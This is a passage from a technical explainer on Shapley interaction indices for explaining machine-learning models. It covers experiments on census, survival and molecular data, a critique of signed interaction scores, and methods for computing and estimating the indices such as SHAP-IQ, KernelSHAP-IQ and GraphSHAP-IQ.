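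and the Möbius interaction of the pair is

$$m(12) = x_1 + x_2 - (1+\rho)(x_1 + x_2) = -\rho(x_1 + x_2).$$

The model only adds its two inputs, but the game has an interaction. Each feature alone gets credit for what it reveals about the other, and the interaction removes the double counting. Splitting it equally gives the Shapley value

$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2,$$

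which depends on both features. With $\rho = 0.8$ and the input $(1, 2)$, the amounts are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational, order 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | | 3 |
| Observational, order 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 3 |
| Interventional, order 1 | 1 | 2 | | 3 |
| Interventional, order 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With an observational value function, a large negative interaction index for a pair of features can mean that the features act as substitutes in the model or only that they are correlated in the data, and the index cannot distinguish between these cases.

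### The experiments of 2023

Bordt and von Luxburg published their experiments with the final version of their paper in 2023. They used interventional values and computed the worth of every coalition, so they used only data sets with at most ten features. In one task, models used ten characteristics to predict whether a person in California earned more than \$50,000 a year. The data came from the 2016 census and covered 152,149 people.

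A random forest's prediction for one person was explained at orders 1, 2, 4 and 10. At order 1, the plot has ten bars, one for each feature's Shapley value. At order 10, the values are the Möbius interactions, and interactions among many features make up a large part of each explanation. This is hard to see at the low orders.

A second comparison used a $k$-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts from the 30 most similar people in the training data. For many people, the amount attributed to age was plotted against their age. At order 1 the points scatter widely, because two people of the same age can have different Shapley values for age if their other features differ. The scatter shrinks at orders 2 and 4. At order 10 all points lie on a single curve, since the Möbius interaction of one feature depends only on that feature.

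To compare models, they measured the average degree of interaction,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\sum_S s\,|f_S(x_S)|\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\sum_S |f_S(x_S)|\bigr]},$$

which is the average group size when each group counts in proportion to the absolute value of its Möbius interaction. In the running example, the absolute values sum to 6 for single players, 4 for pairs and 6 for the triple, so the degree is $(6 + 2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 6)/16 = 2$. The measure depends on the value function. With random values instead of a zero baseline, the same model at the same input has a degree of only 1.45, if we leave out the constant term.

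They compared four types of model on four data sets: the income and commuting tasks, credit risk, and the classification of iris flowers.

| Model | Accuracy | Degree of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| GAM without interactions | Close to the others | 1, by construction |
| Gradient-boosted trees, random forest | Usually one of the models slightly above the GAM on the harder tasks | Varies with the model and task |
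| $k$-nearest neighbours | Tends to be below the GAM | Very high |

Models with more interaction were thus not reliably more accurate. A high degree of interaction means that an explanation in terms of a few small groups of features will be poor, but the model can still be explained in other ways. For example, one can explain a nearest-neighbours prediction by showing the neighbours.

Their last experiment tested how many samples the interventional averages need. The model was the checkerboard function mentioned earlier, whose only effect is a single interaction when the data are uniform. They estimated the index of order 10 using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each worth, and repeated this on five random data sets.

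With too few samples, the estimates showed false effects for smaller groups of features. For a three-way checkerboard, these false effects vanished and the estimates became precise as the number of samples grew. For a seven-way checkerboard, the estimates reliably detected the seven-way interaction, but the amounts were still imprecise even with a million samples. A Möbius interaction combines eight worths for three features and 128 for seven, each with its own sampling error.

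The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in a nearest-neighbours classifier fitted to the commuting task. The largest single-feature effect was 0.236 with 500 samples, 0.248 with 5,000 and 0.251 with all 133,549. One interaction among four features was 0.0043 with 500 samples but 0.0009 with 5,000 and 0.0005 with all of them, so most of the first estimate was noise.

### Survival models

Survival models predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Langbein and colleagues apply k-SII, which they call n-Shapley values, to these models at order 2 with interventional values. Their method, SurvSHAP-IQ, builds a separate game for each point in time. The worth of a coalition is the predicted probability of surviving to that time, compared with the average patient. Plotting the index values against time shows when a feature or a pair of features matters.

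The interactions depend on which model output one explains. A patient's hazard is the momentary risk of the event, and many survival models add up the features' effects on its logarithm. Suppose two risk factors each double the hazard. With a baseline hazard of 1, the worths are 1 for neither factor, 2 for each alone and 4 for both, so the pair has an interaction of $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$. On the logarithmic scale the interaction is zero. Langbein and colleagues prove that even a standard Cox model without interaction terms has interactions when one explains its hazard or survival probability. A doctor who sees such an interaction therefore cannot conclude from it that the two factors affect each other biologically.

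The method was tested in ten simulated scenarios with known formulas, 1,000 observations and three independent features. On the logarithmic scale, no scenario had interactions among more than two features, and the recovery theorem applies on that scale. In one scenario, only feature 1 had an effect that changed over time. As expected, the amounts for features 2 and 3 and for the pairs stayed constant, and the pair of features 2 and 3, which does not appear in the formula, received zero.

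In another scenario, the formula contained the term $0.2\,x_1x_3^2\log(t+1)$, and the effect of feature 1 alone was constant over time. The amount attributed to feature 1 still changed over time, for the same reason as with $x_1x_2$ above. Because $x_3^2$ has a mean of 1, $0.2\,x_1\log(t+1)$ goes to feature 1 and only the remainder goes to the pair of features 1 and 3.

Langbein and colleagues also report that the amounts added up to the prediction with an error below 0.001 for the true survival functions and below 0.015 for fitted models. But efficiency guarantees the correct total even when individual interactions are wrong, so the terms recovered in the simulations are much better evidence.

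On real data, they explained a model that predicts survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, from nine features. Given two patients, the model correctly predicts which one survives longer about 76 percent of the time. In the validation set of 77 patients, a small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each increased predicted survival, but the pair's interaction value was negative, which they interpret as redundancy. At order 2, a pair's value also includes shares of all larger interactions that contain the pair, so the model may not treat these two features as substitutes in every context.

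A second model combined microscope images with eight clinical features of 990 breast cancer patients. A patient had 523 image patches on average, too many to use as players, so the players were the eight clinical features and the six patches with the largest weights in the model. For one patient, at 4.24 years, cancer-free lymph nodes interacted strongly with breast-conserving surgery. The image patches interacted with one another, and so did the clinical features, but none of the six patches interacted with a clinical feature. These results describe a single prediction, and the patches left out could still interact with the clinical data.

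### Is one number per group enough?

Aghilar and colleagues argued in June 2026 that signed interaction scores are the wrong kind of output. Their example is a model with three inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If any input is unknown, the expected output is $\tfrac12$, so the only nonzero Möbius interaction among the inputs is that of all three. This interaction is $\tfrac12$ when the output is 1 and $-\tfrac12$ when the output is 0.

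According to the paper's theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero in this game, so they do not show the effect, while the SII and k-SII at order 2 give each pair $\pm\tfrac14$. The argument in the appendix is that a pair's Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores depend only on that pair's Möbius interaction.

At order 2 this is false. Bordt and von Luxburg list the weights of both indices, and a three-way interaction enters a pair's score with weight $\tfrac13$ under Shapley-Taylor and $\tfrac12$ under Faith-Shap. When the output is 1, the amounts are:

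| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | | 1/2 |
| k-SII, order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | | 1/2 |
| All three, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Efficiency alone refutes the claim for Shapley-Taylor at order 2. Single features receive zero here, so if the pairs also received zero, the attributions would not sum to the required $\tfrac12$. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* also notes that Shapley-Taylor at order 2 projects larger interactions onto pairs. The claim is correct at order 3, where the pairs receive zero and the triple receives the whole effect.

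Their experiment has a related problem. They trained small networks on the example and divided the size of their own measures by the size of each index's pair score, which gave 411 for k-SII and 320 for Shapley-Taylor. With the exact values, their measures sum to $\tfrac12$ and the k-SII score is $\tfrac14$, so the k-SII ratio should be about 2. A ratio of 411 requires pair scores near 0.001. They may have averaged the signed scores over many inputs, which would mostly cancel them because outputs of 0 and 1 give opposite signs. The ratio also compares different quantities, because their measures describe changes in prediction error and the indices describe changes in the output.

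The critique is still partly valid, as the running example shows. Players 2 and 3 together lose 2 when player 1 is absent and gain 4 when player 1 is present. At order 2, the pair has a single score of 1. Aghilar and colleagues would report two numbers for the pair, the largest gain over all coalitions as synergy and the largest loss as redundancy. Using worths instead of prediction errors, these are 4 and 2.

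But an index with one number per group can also express this change of sign. At order 3 the pair has $-2$ and the triple has 6, so the pair's interaction is $-2$ without player 1 and $-2 + 6 = 4$ with player 1. The Möbius interactions of all groups determine the whole game, although each is a single number. Restricting the index to small groups hides the change of sign. Aghilar and colleagues limit their theorem to models like their example and do not present it as a general impossibility result.

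With many features nobody can read the amounts for all groups, and a range can then be more useful than an average. For single features, Aghilar and colleagues report three numbers:

- uniqueness, the smallest contribution to any coalition;
- redundancy, the contribution when alone minus the smallest;
- synergy, the largest contribution minus the contribution when alone.

If the three players earn 9 together instead of 12, player 3 has a Shapley value of zero, as a dummy does. But its contributions range from −2 to 1 and it adds nothing alone, so its three numbers are −2, 2 and 1, while a dummy's are all 0. However, these numbers do not divide the total among the players, and a single unusual coalition can produce either extreme.

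They also tried these measures on ten attention heads of GPT-2, a small language model, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. An attention head is a component that moves information between words. They evaluated all 1,024 coalitions of heads. Keeping one of the heads and removing the other nine reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.235, compared with removing all ten, but in its best coalition the same head increased the preference by 0.783. Testing each head alone would have missed this increase. They did not compute k-SII for the heads, so the experiment does not show whether k-SII of order 2 or 3 would have missed it too.

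## Computing and estimating the index

To compute the index, one evaluates the worths of coalitions, uses them to calculate the SIIs of all groups of up to $k$ players, and combines the SIIs with Bernoulli weights. The worths take up almost all the computing time, because each one requires running the model. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, 20 have about a million and 30 about a billion. At a hundredth of a second per run, evaluating them takes about ten seconds, three hours and four months, respectively. Interventional values multiply the number of runs, since each worth is an average over many inputs. With too few inputs, the results are noisy, as the checkerboard test showed.

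### Exact computation from all coalitions

For a fixed group $S$, every coalition $T$ appears in exactly one discrete derivative. We can therefore write the SII as a single sum over all coalitions. With $\ell$ for the number of players that $S$ and $T$ share,

$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{s-\ell}\, \frac{(t-\ell)!\,(n-s-t+\ell)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, v(T).$$

For a pair among three players the fraction is always $\tfrac12$. A worth counts positively if the coalition contains both members of the pair or neither, and negatively if it contains only one:

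$$\mathrm{SII}(12) = \tfrac12(0 + 0 + 8 + 12) - \tfrac12(4 + 2 + 4 + 0) = 5.$$

The exact mode of shapiq uses this form, and its documentation describes it as feasible for small games, such as those with 5 to 14 players. At order 3, a 14-player game has 16,384 coalitions and 469 non-empty groups of up to three players, so the computation takes about 7.7 million additions. A computer does these quickly, so evaluating the model remains the slowest step.

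To compute the index from the SIIs, shapiq adds each group's SII to the index value of every non-empty subset of that group, after multiplying it by the Bernoulli number for the difference in size between the group and the subset. The empty group receives $v(\emptyset)$ instead of its SII.

In the documented code, calling this function directly can return wrong values because it uses every SII in its input, including those of groups larger than the requested order. With all seven SIIs of the running example and a requested order of 2, it would return 4, 2 and 0 for the players and 2, 0 and −2 for the pairs. These are the order-3 amounts without the triple, and they sum to 6 instead of 12. The library's exact mode avoids this because it computes SIIs only up to the requested order.

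### Starting from Möbius interactions

If a game has few non-zero Möbius interactions and we know them, we don't need the worths of all coalitions. The converter in shapiq applies the Möbius form of the SII to a list of these interactions and then aggregates the SIIs as before.

The amount of computation depends on how many non-zero interactions are in the list and how many players each one involves. Suppose a game with 100 players has 1,000 non-zero interactions, each among five players. Up to order 2, each interaction contributes to the SIIs of five players and ten pairs, so 15,000 additions give all the SIIs, although the game has about $10^{30}$ coalitions. The same list also gives the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices, so comparing all three requires no further model runs.

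To test estimators on games too large for exact computation, researchers add up random unanimity games, whose Möbius interactions they know. They convert these interactions to Shapley interaction indices and compare the estimates with these values.

### Sampling coalitions

For an ordinary model with 30 features, neither route is practical, so one has to estimate the SIIs from a sample of coalitions. In SHAP-IQ, Fumagalli and colleagues estimate the sum over all coalitions given above. This lets one use each coalition's worth in the estimate for every group. In the running example, $v(13) = 4$ contributes −2 to the SII of the pair 12, 2 to that of 13 and −2 to that of 23.

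Permutation sampling, an older method, draws random joining orders and updates the estimates only for groups whose members join consecutively. With 20 players, each order updates 19 of the 190 pairs, and each update requires the worths of several coalitions.

SHAP-IQ first evaluates all the smallest and largest coalitions, of which there are few. It uses the rest of its budget to sample coalitions of intermediate size at random, and divides each contribution by the probability of drawing that coalition. The estimates are unbiased, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled coalitions. SHAP-IQ also subtracts $v(\emptyset)$ from every worth beforehand, which leaves the SII unchanged but prevents a large baseline from adding noise to the estimates.

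Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews and on an image classifier. They used 14 players in each case so that they could also compute the exact values. SHAP-IQ estimated the SIIs more accurately than permutation sampling, but a regression method was better for Faith-Shap on the language model.

### Successive regressions

A regression can also estimate the SII. Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values by fitting an additive game to sampled coalitions. KernelSHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, starts with this fit, subtracts it from the worths, fits the SIIs of pairs to the remainder, subtracts that fit too, and goes on to triples. Finally, it aggregates all the SIIs into k-SII.

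The regression for pairs has to fit the step from order 1 to order 2, which lowers a coalition's rebuilt worth by half the SII of every pair that the coalition splits. A coalition and its complement split the same pairs, so the fit gives both the same value. The running example shows the result:

| Coalition and complement | Remainders after order 1 | Average | Pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 23 | −3, −5 | −4 | 12, 13 |
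| 2 and 13 | −2, −4 | −3 | 12, 23 |
| 3 and 12 | −1, −3 | −2 | 13, 23 |

With equal weights, the best fit is the average of each row. The SIIs of pairs 12 and 13 must therefore sum to 8, those of 12 and 23 to 6, and those of 13 and 23 to 4. The only solution is 5 for pair 12, 3 for pair 13 and 1 for pair 23, which are the correct SIIs.

With more players, the regression for groups of $k$ players must give a coalition of $t$ players weight $1/\binom{n-2k}{t-k}$ if $t$ is between $k$ and $n-k$, and an extremely large weight otherwise. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the correct index for single players and, if there are at least four players, for pairs. For larger groups they conjecture, with support from numerical checks, that the index is correct if the regression covers only the coalitions of intermediate size and the remaining ones enter with their ordinary SII weights.

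In their experiments, KernelSHAP-IQ estimated pairwise SIIs better than the sampling methods for models of bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. On the language model, SVARM-IQ, which samples separately within groups of similar coalitions, did about as well as KernelSHAP-IQ for pairs but worse for triples. The main weakness of successive regressions is that poor estimates for players and pairs distort the remainder to which the method fits the triples.

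A simpler version fits all group sizes in one regression. Its estimates are often accurate with few model calls, but for pairs and larger groups they do not converge to the correct Shapley interaction indices as the number of calls grows.

### Why the estimated amounts have the right total

The efficiency proof showed that aggregation leaves the total unchanged. The estimated index therefore sums to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ whenever the estimated Shapley values do, no matter how inaccurate the estimated SIIs of larger groups are.

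The players' estimates in SHAP-IQ sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ because of the weights, whereas Kernel SHAP imposes this total as a constraint. Each player in SHAP-IQ starts with an equal share of the total. A sampled coalition of $t$ players then changes each member's estimate in proportion to $1 - \tfrac tn$ and each other player's in proportion to $-\tfrac tn$. The combined changes are proportional to $t(1 - \tfrac tn)$ for the $t$ members and $-(n-t)\tfrac tn$ for the $n - t$ others, so they sum to zero.

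### How errors grow with the order

Suppose the estimated SIIs have independent errors, all with variance $\sigma^2$. The explicit form of the index adds $B_r\,\mathrm{SII}(S \cup R)$ over all sets $R$ of $r$ further players, of which there are $\binom{n-s}{r}$. The variances add up to

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\Phi_k(S) = \sigma^2 \sum_{r=0}^{k-s} B_r^2 \binom{n-s}{r}.$$

For one player among 20 this gives:

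| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, in units of $\sigma^2$ | 1 | 5.75 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 30.2 | 644 | 19,700 | 126,000 |

At order 2, the player's amount includes half the SII of each of 19 pairs, and these terms together add $\tfrac{19}{4}\sigma^2$. At low orders the growth comes from the number of groups, because the Bernoulli numbers are small.

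The equal variances assumed in the table are an idealisation. When all coalition sizes are equally likely, Thies and colleagues' bound on the variance of the estimator used in SHAP-IQ is proportional to $\log n$ for a single player and to $n^{s-1}$ for a group of $s \ge 2$ players. If the variance for each pair were ten times that for a player, the 5.75 in the table would become 48.5.

Independence of the errors is also an idealisation, and the actual error can be much smaller than it implies. Suppose SHAP-IQ samples the coalition 12 in a four-player game. The coalition's worth has weight $\tfrac13$ in the estimates for the pairs 12 and 34, and $-\tfrac16$ in the estimates for the four pairs it splits. The weights for the three pairs that contain player 1 sum to $\tfrac13 - \tfrac16 - \tfrac16 = 0$, so the sample adds no error to the correction for player 1, even though it affects each pair's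 estimate.

This works for any number of players. Let $D_i(p)$ be player $i$'s expected marginal contribution when every other player is present with probability $p$. Its derivative is the sum of the expected interactions of $i$ with each other player. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{SII}(ij) = \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus i)\bigr] - \bigl[v(i) - v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

For player 1 in the running example this is $12 - 4 = 8$, the sum of the SIIs 5 and 3. Order 2 therefore corrects a player's Shapley value by half the difference between what the player adds when joining last and when joining first. For 20 players, 42 worths are enough to compute all these corrections exactly.

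Differentiating further shows that the corrections at order $k$ depend only on coalitions with fewer than $k$ or more than $n-k$ players. At order 3, 20 players have 422 such coalitions. If SHAP-IQ evaluates all of them, the random samples add no error to the corrections, and each group's amount has the same variance as its SII. At order 2, the variance of a single player's amount is then $\sigma^2$ instead of $5.75\sigma^2$. The very large weights in KernelSHAP-IQ enforce the same identity for pairs, provided the sample includes every coalition of one player and every coalition of all but one player.

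The table is thus a better guide for methods such as permutation sampling, where the errors of different pairs may not cancel. These methods could also use exact corrections instead of estimated ones, but the amounts would then no longer be guaranteed to add up to the right total.

Even with exact corrections, the estimates for the largest groups are numerous and noisy. Fumagalli and colleagues noticed this when they plotted SHAP-IQ estimates of order 4 as stacked bars. With 14 features, each feature's bars combine shares from 13 pairs, 78 triples and 286 groups of four. The plot stacks positive and negative shares separately, so random errors lengthen both bars instead of cancelling. A version that used only the fully evaluated small and large coalitions, without random samples, gave a more accurate picture.

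At very high orders, large Bernoulli numbers magnify errors in the SIIs. $B_{20}$, for example, is about −529. In a game where 21 players earn 1 only if all of them are present, each player should receive zero at order 21, but the explicit form reaches this zero by adding terms as large as 6,460 and −6,872. If the SIIs of all groups of 17 players were 0.1 percent too large, each player would receive −6.9 instead. Double-precision arithmetic, with about 16 digits, is accurate enough for this sum, but estimated SIIs are not. For the index of order $n$, it is better to compute the Möbius interactions directly from the worths.

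### Graph neural networks

For some models, the structure shows in advance which Möbius interactions are zero. Muschalik and colleagues use this for graph neural networks, which make predictions about objects such as molecules. The players are the nodes of the graph, which for a molecule are its atoms. Each layer updates every node with information from its neighbours, so after two layers a node's representation depends only on nodes at most two steps away.

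If the network then sums or averages the nodes' representations and applies a linear function, the prediction is a sum of terms that each depend on one neighbourhood. A group of nodes that does not fit inside any neighbourhood has a Möbius interaction of zero, for the same reason that a model with terms of at most $k$ features has no interactions among more than $k$ features.

GraphSHAP-IQ lists all groups of nodes that fit inside some neighbourhood. It runs the model once for each group to get its worth, replacing the features of all other nodes with their average over the graph. Every subset of a listed group is also on the list, so these worths determine all the Möbius interactions. GraphSHAP-IQ then converts these interactions to k-SII or another index of any order.

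For a chain of 100 nodes and a network with one layer, this method needs 396 model calls instead of about $10^{30}$. Each neighbourhood is a node with its neighbours on either side, so the list contains the empty group, 100 single nodes, 99 pairs of neighbours, 98 pairs two steps apart and 98 triples. Real graphs are more complex, but Muschalik and colleagues obtained exact values for many graphs of over 100 nodes with fewer than $10^5$ calls, where brute force would need over $10^{30}$. Across eight chemical data sets, the method reduced the number of calls by factors of $10^4$ to $10^9$ for networks with one layer and $10^2$ to $10^6$ for networks with three.

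They explained several predictions about molecules:

- A network correctly classified a molecule of 30 atoms as mutagenic. Chemists know that nitrogen dioxide groups (NO₂) can cause mutations. At order 2, the largest contributions came from the interactions along the bonds in these groups, not from the nitrogen atoms alone. The explanation took 7,693 calls instead of about a billion.
- For a molecule of 21 atoms that contains a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction was that of the ring's six carbon atoms.
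- Pyridine has a similar ring, but with a nitrogen atom in place of one carbon. The network correctly classified it as not benzene, and the Shapley values singled out the nitrogen.

A low order would also make the benzene ring hard for a chemist to recognise. At order 2, k-SII gives each of the ring's 15 pairs of atoms a fifth of the six-way interaction and each atom minus a third of it.

The method is exact only if the last steps of the network are linear. When Muschalik and colleagues replaced them with a small neural network, interactions appeared between nodes that share no neighbourhood. Dense graphs and networks with many layers can also make the list too long. Leaving out the larger groups then gives an approximation.

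### Tree, proxy and tensor methods

Three faster methods appeared in 2026, but their published tests measure other indices than k-SII.

| Method | Output | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | SII | Ensembles of decision trees |
| ProxySHAP | Estimates of the SII and Banzhaf interactions | Any model |
| TT-FSI | Faith-Shap | Any model for which all $2^n$ worths are known |

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, by Wettenstein and colleagues, computes the SII from its integral over $p$. The integrand is a polynomial, so evaluating it at a few well-chosen points is enough to compute its average exactly. For $2 + 6p$, the polynomial of players 1 and 2 in the running example, one point, $p = \tfrac12$, is enough. In the paper's tests on trees, eight points were enough to reach the precision of the computer's output.

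On a CPU, the method computed pairwise SIIs 3.8 to 58 times as fast as the existing TreeSHAP code. On a graphics processor, it was faster for eight of eleven ensembles and slower for the other three. In a test on a single prediction against TreeSHAP-IQ, an earlier method for larger groups, the method was 12 times as fast for pairs and 1,209 times as fast for groups of six.

To obtain k-SII, one computes the SIIs for every group size up to $k$ and aggregates them. XGBoost, a library for tree ensembles, has adopted the CPU code. It returns pairwise results in the matrix format of Lundberg and colleagues, so users can read the order-2 index directly. The method fills in missing features from the proportions of training data that follow each branch, so two trees that make identical predictions can have different explanations.

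ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, applies tree methods to models that are not trees. It evaluates a sample of coalitions, trains a tree ensemble to predict their worths, and computes the ensemble's SIIs exactly. It can also estimate the SIIs of the ensemble's errors with the formula from SHAP-IQ and add them as a correction. On 54 data sets it had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, an earlier tree-based estimator, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models tested were tree ensembles, which may favour the method, but it kept its advantage on language, image and graph models.

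The correction can make estimates less accurate for large groups, because its variance grows with $n^{s-1}$. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For triples among 100 players, that means well over 10,000 coalitions. Without the correction, the aggregated amounts add up to the tree ensemble's prediction, which can differ from the model's. The tree computation works for any index that is a fixed weighted sum of Möbius interactions, so it could also produce k-SII directly.

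TT-FSI, by Kim and Lee, speeds up only the calculation that follows the model runs. It breaks the conversion from worths to Faith-Shap amounts into a chain of small tensors that process one feature at a time. It was up to 280 times as fast as a basic implementation and 85 times as fast as the exact mode of shapiq, and it used up to 290 times less memory. With 20 features it took less than ten seconds, not counting the time to compute the million worths it needs as input.

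Part of this gain comes from an inefficiency in how shapiq computes Faith-Shap. Its exact mode stores the regression weights in a $2^n \times 2^n$ table, which takes 8.6 gigabytes for 15 features and almost 9 terabytes for 20. The exact mode for k-SII adds up weighted worths and needs no such table.
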